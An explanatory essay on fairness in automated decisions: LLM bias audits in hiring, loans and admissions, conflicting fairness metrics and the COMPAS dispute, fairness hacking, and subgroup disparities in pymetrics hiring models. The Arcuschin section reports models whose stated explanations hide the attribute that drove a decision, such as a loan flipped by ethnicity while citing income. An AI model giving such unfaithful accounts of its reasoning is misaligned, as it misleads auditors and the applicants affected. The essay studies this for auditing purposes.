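### Searching for biases that nobody suspected

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of what to test. They gave seven models three tasks: choosing applicants to interview for a technical job at Meta (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students to university (1,500 synthetic applications). The search has five steps:

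1. **Propose attributes.** A program sorts the files into ten clusters and picks three files from each. A language model reads these 30 files and lists attributes that might sway a biased evaluator. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions.
2. **Write the pairs.** A second language model writes two versions of each file, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. Another model checks whether the rewriting changed anything else. This check removed 42% of the proposed attributes.
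3. **Discard stated reasons.** The tested model judges the original files and explains its decisions. If more than 30% of the explanations give an attribute as a reason, the program drops it.
4. **Count the flips.** The tested model judges both versions of each file. The program reads the explanations for the flipped decisions and again drops any attribute that more than 30% of them cite.
5. **Rule out chance.** The program applies McNemar's test with a stricter threshold. If it tested 80 attributes at the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about four false discoveries. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of attributes, which here gives a threshold of about 0.06%.

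The program starts with 200 files and doubles the sample at each stage. It stops early if the evidence for a bias is strong or if an attribute has almost no chance of passing.

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in one model's instructions. The search caught 34 of the 40 biases the model was told to hide and correctly discarded all 40 that the model was told to state openly.

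On the seven unmodified models it found 52 unstated biases. They shifted approval rates by 1.5 to 6.0 points, with an average of 3.4.

| Favoured attribute | Task | Models (of 7) | Shift in approval rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Hiring | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Women | Loans | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Women | Admissions | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Black applicants or Black-sounding names | Hiring | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
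| Racial or ethnic minorities | Loans | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | Admissions | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |
| Minority religion | Loans | 1 | 3.7 |
| Fluent Spanish | Hiring | 1 | 4.0 |
| Proficient English | Loans | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | Loans | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

One loan application came from a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it, writing that the income was suspiciously high for a janitor and might indicate fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved it and described the same income as strong. Neither explanation gave ethnicity as a reason.

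Every detected gender bias favoured women, and every detected bias by race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 such results for gender and 21 for race and ethnicity, leaving out Grok 4.1 Fast. These results are not all independent, because the search often tested the same attribute in several wordings. The 22 gender results come from 12 combinations of model and task. The hiring task also used résumés from Karvonen and Marks, so the two studies' hiring results are not fully independent of each other. The loan and admissions results are more independent.

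The last three rows of the table are the new discoveries that a test limited to race and gender would have missed. QwQ-32B, an open model from China's Qwen team, favoured applicants who spoke Spanish although the job description didn't ask for it. To check whether any extra language had the same effect, the researchers tested Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models, with 200 pairs for each language. Spanish raised approval by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German had little effect and the results for Mandarin were mixed. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity or culture. But the samples were small, and none of these results passed the strict threshold.

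An unstated bias isn't necessarily a model's largest bias. In a hiring test, proficient English raised approval by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but the search left it out because 79% of the explanations mentioned it.

The 30% limit can also miss biases because the search counts an attribute as stated even if the explanation mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this, describing demographic details in loan files as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its original explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The search found no unstated biases in Grok's admissions decisions, largely because Grok mentions so many attributes. If an explanation falsely denies using race, the search still counts race as stated, although the denial may mislead an auditor more than silence would.

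### Why the University of Washington study found the opposite

In a news release on an earlier résumé study, the University of Washington (2024) reported that language models "favored white-associated names 85% of the time" and never preferred Black men's names to white men's. This seems to contradict the results above, but the researchers, Wilson and Caliskan (2025), describe a very different kind of test in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*.

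The three models were *embedding models*, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A program compared each résumé's list with a job description's list and selected the closest 10% of résumés. Nobody asked the models to judge an applicant or explain a choice. Developers train embedding models mainly to match texts, so these models may never receive the training that teaches chatbots which answers people find offensive.

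The names also differed in how common they were. Wilson and Caliskan wanted to reflect the US population, so they chose white names about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names in a large collection of text. If a rare name makes a résumé look less similar to a job description, part of the gap comes from rarity rather than race. Applicants with rare names are disadvantaged whichever the cause, but a test with equally common names could miss this disadvantage.

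The 85% is a share of 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations, not a share of applicants. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the rest. A model that selected white names only slightly more often, but reliably in every occupation, would score 100% on this measure, so the 85% can't be compared with a 3-point gap in approval rates.

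The year of the model seems to matter too. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same test, so differences in test design can't explain why the models' results differed. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants and men. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. After correction for the number of models, seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and six showed no clear difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

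| Study | Models | Task | What the researchers varied | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Judge a speaker | Dialect | Speakers of standard English |
| Bai and colleagues | Eight chatbots tested in 2024 | Assign two people to two roles | Names and group labels | Mostly the stereotyped choice |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three embedding models | Rank résumés by similarity | Names | White names, men's names |
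| Karvonen and Marks | Chatbots from 2024–25 | Yes or no, with company details | Names, colleges | Black applicants, women |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Mostly chatbots from 2025 | Yes or no, with reasoning | Many attributes | Minorities, women, formal English |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 chatbots from 2023–26 | Yes or no, without reasoning | Names | White names and men in 2023, then the reverse or neither |

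A common explanation is overcorrection: training intended to stop models from disadvantaging minorities and women has made models favor them instead. The change between 2023 and 2024 is consistent with this, but the evidence for that change includes only one model from 2023, and developers changed many other things in the same period. Arcuschin and colleagues offer overcorrection as a hypothesis and say they have no direct evidence for it. A good test would compare a model before and after this training, with everything else the same.

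Even if the explanation is right, these models may not favour minority applicants overall. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, favoured Black-sounding names in hiring and minority applicants in admissions. In loan decisions, it marked people down for grammatical errors and a casual tone. An immigrant with a foreign name and imperfect English could benefit from one bias and be harmed by the other. A test that changes only names would detect only the first bias, much as direct questions about African Americans missed the prejudice against their dialect.

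The wording of a job advertisement can also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in advertisements. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, the models gave the lowest ratings when playing Black job seekers, at about 6.8 out of 10 for both men and women. This isn't necessarily a bias against Black applicants, since real people might also lose interest in an employer that seems not to want them.

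### Tests of newer models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2025. Gao and colleagues tested models released up to April 2026, but they allowed only one-word answers and turned off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Their results therefore show whether a model's decisions shifted, but not whether its explanation would have included the reason.

Developers run their own bias tests and report the results in *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed similarly to its earlier models on prompts about "bias and integrity". The summary in the Claude Opus 5 card similarly describes that model as comparable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1's results "mixed" compared with those of Mythos 5, but those results also cover other matters, such as harmful requests and users'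 wellbeing.

These summaries compare each model with an earlier one, so an employer can't use them to estimate how large a gap to expect when the model screens résumés. A good result on a general bias test is also weak evidence about hiring. GPT-4 passed several such tests before Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations in it, and the models Karvonen and Marks studied looked fair until the prompts included text from a company's careers page.

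### What a paired test can miss

The two versions of a file may differ in more than the intended attribute. A new first name can suggest age or class as well as race, and replacing "He" with "She" may matter more in a résumé full of stereotypically male jobs. The wording of the change also affects the result. When Arcuschin and colleagues generated the gender variants three times for one model, the estimated advantage for women was 2.0 points twice and 0.2 points once. The size of the estimate was therefore unreliable, although its direction was the same each time.

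Comparing one name with another can also hide an effect that both names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical résumés without names. One model, a fast version of Gemini, gave an underqualified applicant a lower score when the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or White person than when there was no name. If the penalty is similar for every group, a test that compares Black names with White names will detect little or none of it.

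An automated search also tests only the attributes that a person or model proposes. Whether an applicant used AI to write a cover letter might affect the decision, but the search will test this only if it is on the list. Researchers can add attributes by hand, so applicants or the groups that represent them could suggest some. The search can also easily miss small effects of the attributes it tests. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and the strict threshold, it reliably detects only shifts of about 4 to 5 points or more. It still finds some smaller ones, but an attribute's absence from the results doesn't show that it had no effect.

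Finally, a paired test doesn't determine which shifts are wrong. Gao and colleagues apply a standard of equal treatment, under which a preference for either race is unfair. The four-fifths rule can allow such a preference because it uses the ratio between selection rates. If a model interviews 50% of women and 47% of men, the impact ratio is 0.94, which passes the rule's 0.8 threshold. If it interviews 10% of women and 7% of men, the gap is still 3 points, but the ratio is 0.70, which fails.

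The preference for good English in loan decisions is harder to judge. Errors in an application's English don't change the applicant's income or credit score. A lender might argue that careful writers are more likely to repay, but it would need repayment records to show this.

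## Whose point of view does each fairness metric take?

A lender with repayment records can count its model's mistakes as well as its decisions. To compare mistakes between groups, it has to choose which ones to count and what to divide them by. Each common choice matches a complaint someone could make about the model, and people in different positions have different complaints.

### Matching metrics to people

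The model in the invented welfare office catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct claims in both groups. Only the base rates of errors differ, at 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

A woman in group B who has filled in her claim correctly might worry about a needless investigation. The false positive rate is her chance of getting one, and it is no higher for her than for an honest claimant in group A.

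Once the office flags her, she needs the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, to know how seriously officials should take the flag. Flags in group B are wrong more often, so she can complain that the office suspects her on weaker evidence. The official who opens her file needs the same number to decide how far to trust the flag.

The false negative rate matters most to people who would have benefited from a flag but whom the model missed, such as sick patients left out of an extra-care programme. The selection rate fits a complaint on behalf of a whole group, such as that an office investigates too many of its members or an employer hires too few, whatever the reason.

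| Who complains | What they want to know | Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest claimant awaiting a decision | How likely is a wrong flag? | False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| A flagged claimant, or the official reading the flag | How likely is this flag to be wrong? | False discovery rate | 20% | 50% |
| Someone who needed the flag | How likely is the model to miss me? | False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
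| The group as a whole | How many of us does the model flag? | Selection rate | 50% | 32% |

For a claimant who isn't sure whether she made a mistake, the chance of a needless investigation is the false positive share, which is 16% in group B and 10% in group A. Amsterdam chose this metric for its own welfare model.

What happens to people flagged as high-risk matters too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Mayson and Grant argue that if a model wrongly rates more Black than white inmates as high-risk, this seems unfair when the rating leads to prison but not when it leads to extra services.

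### Why the metrics conflict

Four quantities describe how the model performs in one group:

- *p* is the base rate.
- *TPR*, the true positive rate, is the share of people with the property whom the model flags. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
- *PPV* is the positive predictive value, or one minus the false discovery rate.
- *FPR* is the false positive rate.

In a group of *N* people, the model makes *N* × *p* × TPR right flags. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. For example, if 80% of flags are right, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who lack the property gives the false positive rate:

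FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 1 × 0.8, also 20%.

Suppose the office improves the model until flags in group B are as reliable as those in group A, while still catching 80% of the errors. Group B's PPV rises to 80%, and its false positive rate becomes 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Flagged people in the two groups now face equally strong evidence, but an honest person in group A is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

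Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to prove that if two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. One exception is a model whose flags are all correct. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so its false negative rates can also be equal. A model whose flags are all wrong is also an exception. Equal base rates remove the conflict but don't guarantee that the metrics will match.

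Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who have the property get the same average score in both groups.
3. People who lack the property get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone who has the property and 0 to everyone else.

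If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals *p*, the share of the group that has the property. Let *y* be the average score of people who have the property and *x* the average score of people who lack it. Then *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, so *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). Suppose the property is fraud, and *p* is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. If *y* is 0.8 in both groups, honest claimants must average 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. When base rates differ, *x* and *y* can both match across groups only if prediction is perfect, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0.

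The calculation doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to human judges as well. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

These theorems rule out equality on every metric at once, but one metric can still improve without another getting worse. When the office made group B's flags more reliable, the group's false discovery rate fell from 50% to 20%, its false positive rate fell from 20% to 5%, and nobody in either group became worse off. If better data halved the number of wrong flags in both groups, the false positive rate would fall to 10% in each. The false discovery rate would fall to 11% in group A and 33% in group B, which would also narrow the gap between them. The office faces hard trade-offs when it has no better data and can only move its thresholds.

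An office can also accept near-equality on one metric. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* proposes minimising a weighted sum of errors while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. This can be more accurate than requiring exact equality, and to set the weights, designers must state how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative.

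### The COMPAS dispute

Both proofs address a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. US courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It relies on a questionnaire that doesn't ask about race. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the test. The journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants were arrested for a new offence within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a flag. Their published counts give these rates:

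| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both races. It called the gaps in the other error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. It also said that ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice. That is understandable from a judge's position, since a judge sees a defendant's score but can't know whether the defendant will reoffend.

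ProPublica answered that Northpointe was describing how well the tool served its customers, mainly judges, and that the tool looked different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the journalists that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the identity splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were later arrested and only 52% of the white ones, which contributes 1.38. Flagged Black defendants were slightly more likely to be arrested later than flagged white defendants, which contributes 0.85.

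Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. If a flag added ten months to a sentence, then among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants.

People on every side of this debate have confused the denominators of the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe said that COMPAS misclassified 45% of "black, higher risk defendants", but 45% is the false positive rate. The false discovery rate, which is the share of that group misclassified, was 37%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same mistake when it defines the false positive rate.

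*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists' dataset contained too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The correction does change the predictive values, so the error matters more for Northpointe's defence than for ProPublica's accusation.

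### Error rates and the distribution of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, turned Northpointe's reply into a general objection. An error rate averages over everyone above or below the threshold, including people far from it. If one group has more people with middling risks, the model will make more mistakes about that group even if it treats people with the same risk identically. They call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* gives a stricter version of the argument, in which gaps in these metrics follow directly from differences in how risk is distributed within each group when a model is calibrated across both.

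A false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) reports the objection that police could lower it by arresting more innocent people whom the tool rates as low-risk. In Broward County, COMPAS flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest. If police had arrested another 1,795 innocent Black people, all rated low-risk and none arrested again, the rate would have dropped from 45% to 22%, just below the rate for white defendants, but the same 805 people would still have been flagged.

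Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. The threshold depends on the harms and benefits of the decision. For detention before trial, it is the harm of detaining someone divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 50%. Equalising error rates instead would often mean treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or some high-risk members of another as low-risk.

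They don't think calibration is enough either. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated by race. But the bank still turns away reliable Black borrowers who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, even though it could have identified them from the information it chose to ignore.

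The objection is a good reason not to treat a gap in error rates as proof of bias, but the case for a single threshold depends on two assumptions. The first is that the risk estimates are accurate. Researchers tested COMPAS against arrests, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrests measure crime unevenly across races, particularly for minor crimes. A court that applies one threshold may therefore treat people with the same risk of arrest alike, but not people with the same risk of offending.

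The other assumption is that a mistake harms everyone equally. Bail set too high may do more damage to a poor family than to a rich one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Long argues that thresholds should differ between groups when errors harm those groups differently.

### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven statistical criteria proposed as requirements of fairness and argues that at most one of them, calibration within groups, really is a requirement.

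His argument uses an imaginary case. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label, uses it as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. No algorithm could predict better, and this one ignores the rooms entirely. Yet with the coins below, the results differ between the rooms:

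| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate (coins that land heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |

The algorithm violates every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal, because the coins in room B are closer to 0.5 and so harder to predict. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate these ten criteria, and therefore that fairness doesn't require them. His claim concerns predictions rather than the decisions people base on them, and he grants that a violation may still be evidence that something is unfair.

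One reply is that people differ from coins in morally relevant ways. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of heads, but a defendant's score depends on how other people with similar answers behaved. Someone who would never reoffend can therefore get a high score. Grant calls a related problem "evidentiary unfairness". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, poor people who would not reoffend have trouble showing this because living in a poor neighbourhood counts against them.

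Hedden grants that race, unlike the room a person is in, shapes people's lives and has been a basis of oppression. He answers that one counterexample refutes a claim about every fair algorithm. He is right, but narrower claims about disadvantaged groups could still be true. For example, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably harming its predictions for others.

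Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies differently, by challenging calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. Calibration is appealing because a calibrated score "means the same thing" whatever a person's group, but Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel report that among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Calibration by race therefore doesn't tell us what a score of 7 means for a Black woman, because it doesn't establish that race is the right group to use for her.

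Checking more groups won't fully solve the problem. As Hu points out, an imperfect model's scores are never calibrated for the group made up of exactly the people it gets wrong. A reasonable and practical answer is to check only groups that matter socially, but someone then has to choose those groups on moral grounds, because statistics can't determine which ones matter.

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that fairness requires calibration. He argues that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring is unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

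The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a position between these, held by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who compares groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. For COMPAS, the ratio of the two rates was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which might suggest that the tool's makers worried less about wrongly flagging Black people. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason for suspicion but not as proof, because the ratio also depends on base rates. This seems the most defensible way to use all these metrics. Hedden's coin example shows that a gap can arise without unfairness, but it gives no reason to think that the gap in Broward County arose that way.

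### The moral choices inside a metric

If no metric is right everywhere, designers need a way to choose one for a given decision. Under the theory in *Fair equality of chances*, the choice depends only on what would justify treating people differently and what counts as the advantage. A procedure is fair if people who are equal in what justifies different treatment can expect the same amount of the advantage, whatever their group. For the honest claimant, the truth about her claim should determine how she is treated, and the advantage is being left alone, so the rule leads to equal error rates. If the decision itself justifies a difference and the true outcome is the advantage, the rule leads to equal predictive values.

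Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, examine what each metric implies about what people deserve. Requiring equal selection rates implies that the groups are equally deserving on average. Requiring equal false positive and false negative rates implies that people with the same true outcome are equally deserving. In the welfare office, a perfect model would flag 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which fails the first requirement but meets the second.

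The right assumption depends partly on why the groups differ. Job applicants from two groups may have had the same potential but different chances to develop it. Or they may be equally skilled, and only the records of their skills differ. The data look the same in both cases, so the employer needs other evidence to tell which is true.

Whether a fairness metric is appropriate also depends on what the decision does to people. Every qualified applicant gains from a job interview, but a loan harms a borrower who can't repay it. An argument for interviewing equal shares of two groups therefore doesn't automatically support lending to equal shares of them.

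Weerts and colleagues warn that even a well-chosen metric can lose its value once developers optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a developer told to equalise error rates may do so by levelling down, which makes the better-served group worse off without helping anyone else.

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that the fairness of a procedure rests on one formal criterion, which he separates from questions of distributive justice. A welfare office would still face those questions, because it has to decide how to distribute the burden of its mistakes.

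### Choosing a metric because it passes

When metrics disagree, someone who wants a model to look fair can compute many of them and publish only the favourable ones. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a significant result. The welfare office could announce that its false positive and false negative rates are identical across groups and leave out that half of its flags in group B are wrong. A critic could publish only the second fact. Meding and Hagendorff use COMPAS as an example but don't accuse ProPublica or Northpointe of doing this on purpose.

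Another version keeps the metric and changes the groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time for everyone. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone should produce about 50 significant gaps, so a critic could find "discrimination" in a model that has none. A company can also hide a real gap by leaving out the attribute on which its model does badly.

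The Bonferroni correction, which Arcuschin and colleagues used in their search for unstated biases, protects against a critic who tests many attributes and reports a gap that arose by chance. It can also help a company conceal a real gap, because the company could add irrelevant attributes just to make the test stricter. Meding and Hagendorff tested 134 attributes from a health survey. With that many, the correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.04%, and a real gap affecting a small group could easily fail to reach it.

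Auditors can borrow some remedies from science, such as registering the groups and tests they will use before they see any results, publishing every result and reporting margins of error. Meding and Hagendorff consider the defences against switching metrics much less developed. One simple defence is to publish how many people in each group were correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, missed and correctly not flagged. ProPublica published these four counts for each race in its COMPAS analysis, so anyone can use them to calculate both Northpointe's preferred metric and ProPublica's.

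## Who is hidden by a group average?

ProPublica's published counts describe one tool in one county. When a company sells screening models to many employers, its combined decisions across hundreds of jobs may look fair even when the decisions for some of those jobs do not. Researchers found this pattern at pymetrics, whose models screened applicants for 156 employers.

### One vendor's models, job by job

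Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people sent to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. The researchers count these as rejections because positions drew 2,404 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read.

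Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The impact ratio was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had published a pooled analysis that also found no problem.

The 1978 US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for each position. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

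| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

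If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most recommended racial group, they would have received 11,513 more recommendations from their 39,986 applications, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Asian applicants would have received 29,320 more from 115,317 applications, a gap of 25 points. The trade publication HR Dive pointed out that Asian applicants had the largest shortfall in number of any group, although a smaller share of positions had an adverse impact on them.

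Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary of the study, explains the pooled result with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. The published figures suggest that dilution mattered more than cancellation. Only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so few can have strongly favoured other groups over them. Three quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions without measured adverse impact, so a 29-point gap in the remaining quarter shrinks to about 7 points when averaged over all their applications.

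The summary also says that 26% of Black *applicants* applied to positions with adverse impact on them. In the paper, 26% is the share of *applications*, and the share of applicants is 31%. The shares differ because some people apply more than once. If a woman applies to four positions and one has an adverse impact on her group, she counts as an affected applicant, but only a quarter of her applications are affected.

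### How firm are these figures?

Before any correction for the number of tests, 136 positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 75 on Asian applicants. The lower figures in the table use the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions at or below 5%. That is about four false alarms among the 82 positions. The Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, since an agency can investigate a single employer.

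Missing data are a bigger problem. About 60% of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask for it. The researchers expect they undercounted the harm, since they could not count affected people who gave no race or test positions with too few answers. That is convincing for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the people and employers with race data differ from the rest.

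Adverse impact also isn't proof of illegal discrimination. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, and they couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Many of the jobs may fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, although more than half gave no country.

It is unclear why the gaps arose. The games don't ask about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. In a company-funded study, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A model can avoid adverse impact on the people in its test data and still cause it when different people apply, which may have happened here. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, speculates in *Algorithmic Monoculture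 in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) that behaviour in the games may act as a stand-in for race. One game measures risk-taking by having players pop balloons, and people who have been poor may play it more cautiously. She says the study contains no causal evidence.

### When both attributes look fair

An audit of the pymetrics data by gender alone would have found very little, since less than 1% of women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on women. Black women also had a slightly higher pooled selection rate than Black men, at 53% against 52%. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact on Black women, while the equivalent figure for Black men was 35%.

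Both figures are well above the 26% for Black applicants as a whole, although they cover nearly the same applications. Part of the increase comes from the test, which compares each group with the most recommended one. With more and smaller groups, it is more likely that one of them has a high rate by chance. Bommasani and colleagues describe the disparities as similar to those for race alone.

In an extreme case, a subgroup can vanish from the averages completely. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, each is half men and half women, and a model accepts only the men of group A and the women of group B:

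| Selection rate | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Men and women | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, and then group A with group B, can find perfect equality both times even when a model discriminates against some combinations of gender and group. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* and name the problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise without anyone intending it, and they found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data.

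### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

An auditor could check every combination of attributes, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large. Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem:

1. Choose the protected attributes and the ways in which they may combine, such as "woman and over 50".
2. Train a second model to predict the first model's decisions from those attributes alone. To audit false positive rates, use only people who lack the property.
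3. Treat the people for whom the second model predicts acceptance as a possible subgroup. Multiply its share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and everyone's.
4. If the result is above a chosen limit, report the subgroup. Otherwise the first model passes.

This works because attributes unrelated to the decisions can't help predict them. In the example above, someone who knows only a person's gender, or only whether they belong to A or B, can predict the decision no better than a coin toss, but someone who knows both can predict every decision.

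The men of group A are a quarter of the population, and their selection rate is 50 percentage points above the average, so they score 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. This would far exceed a limit of 0.01.

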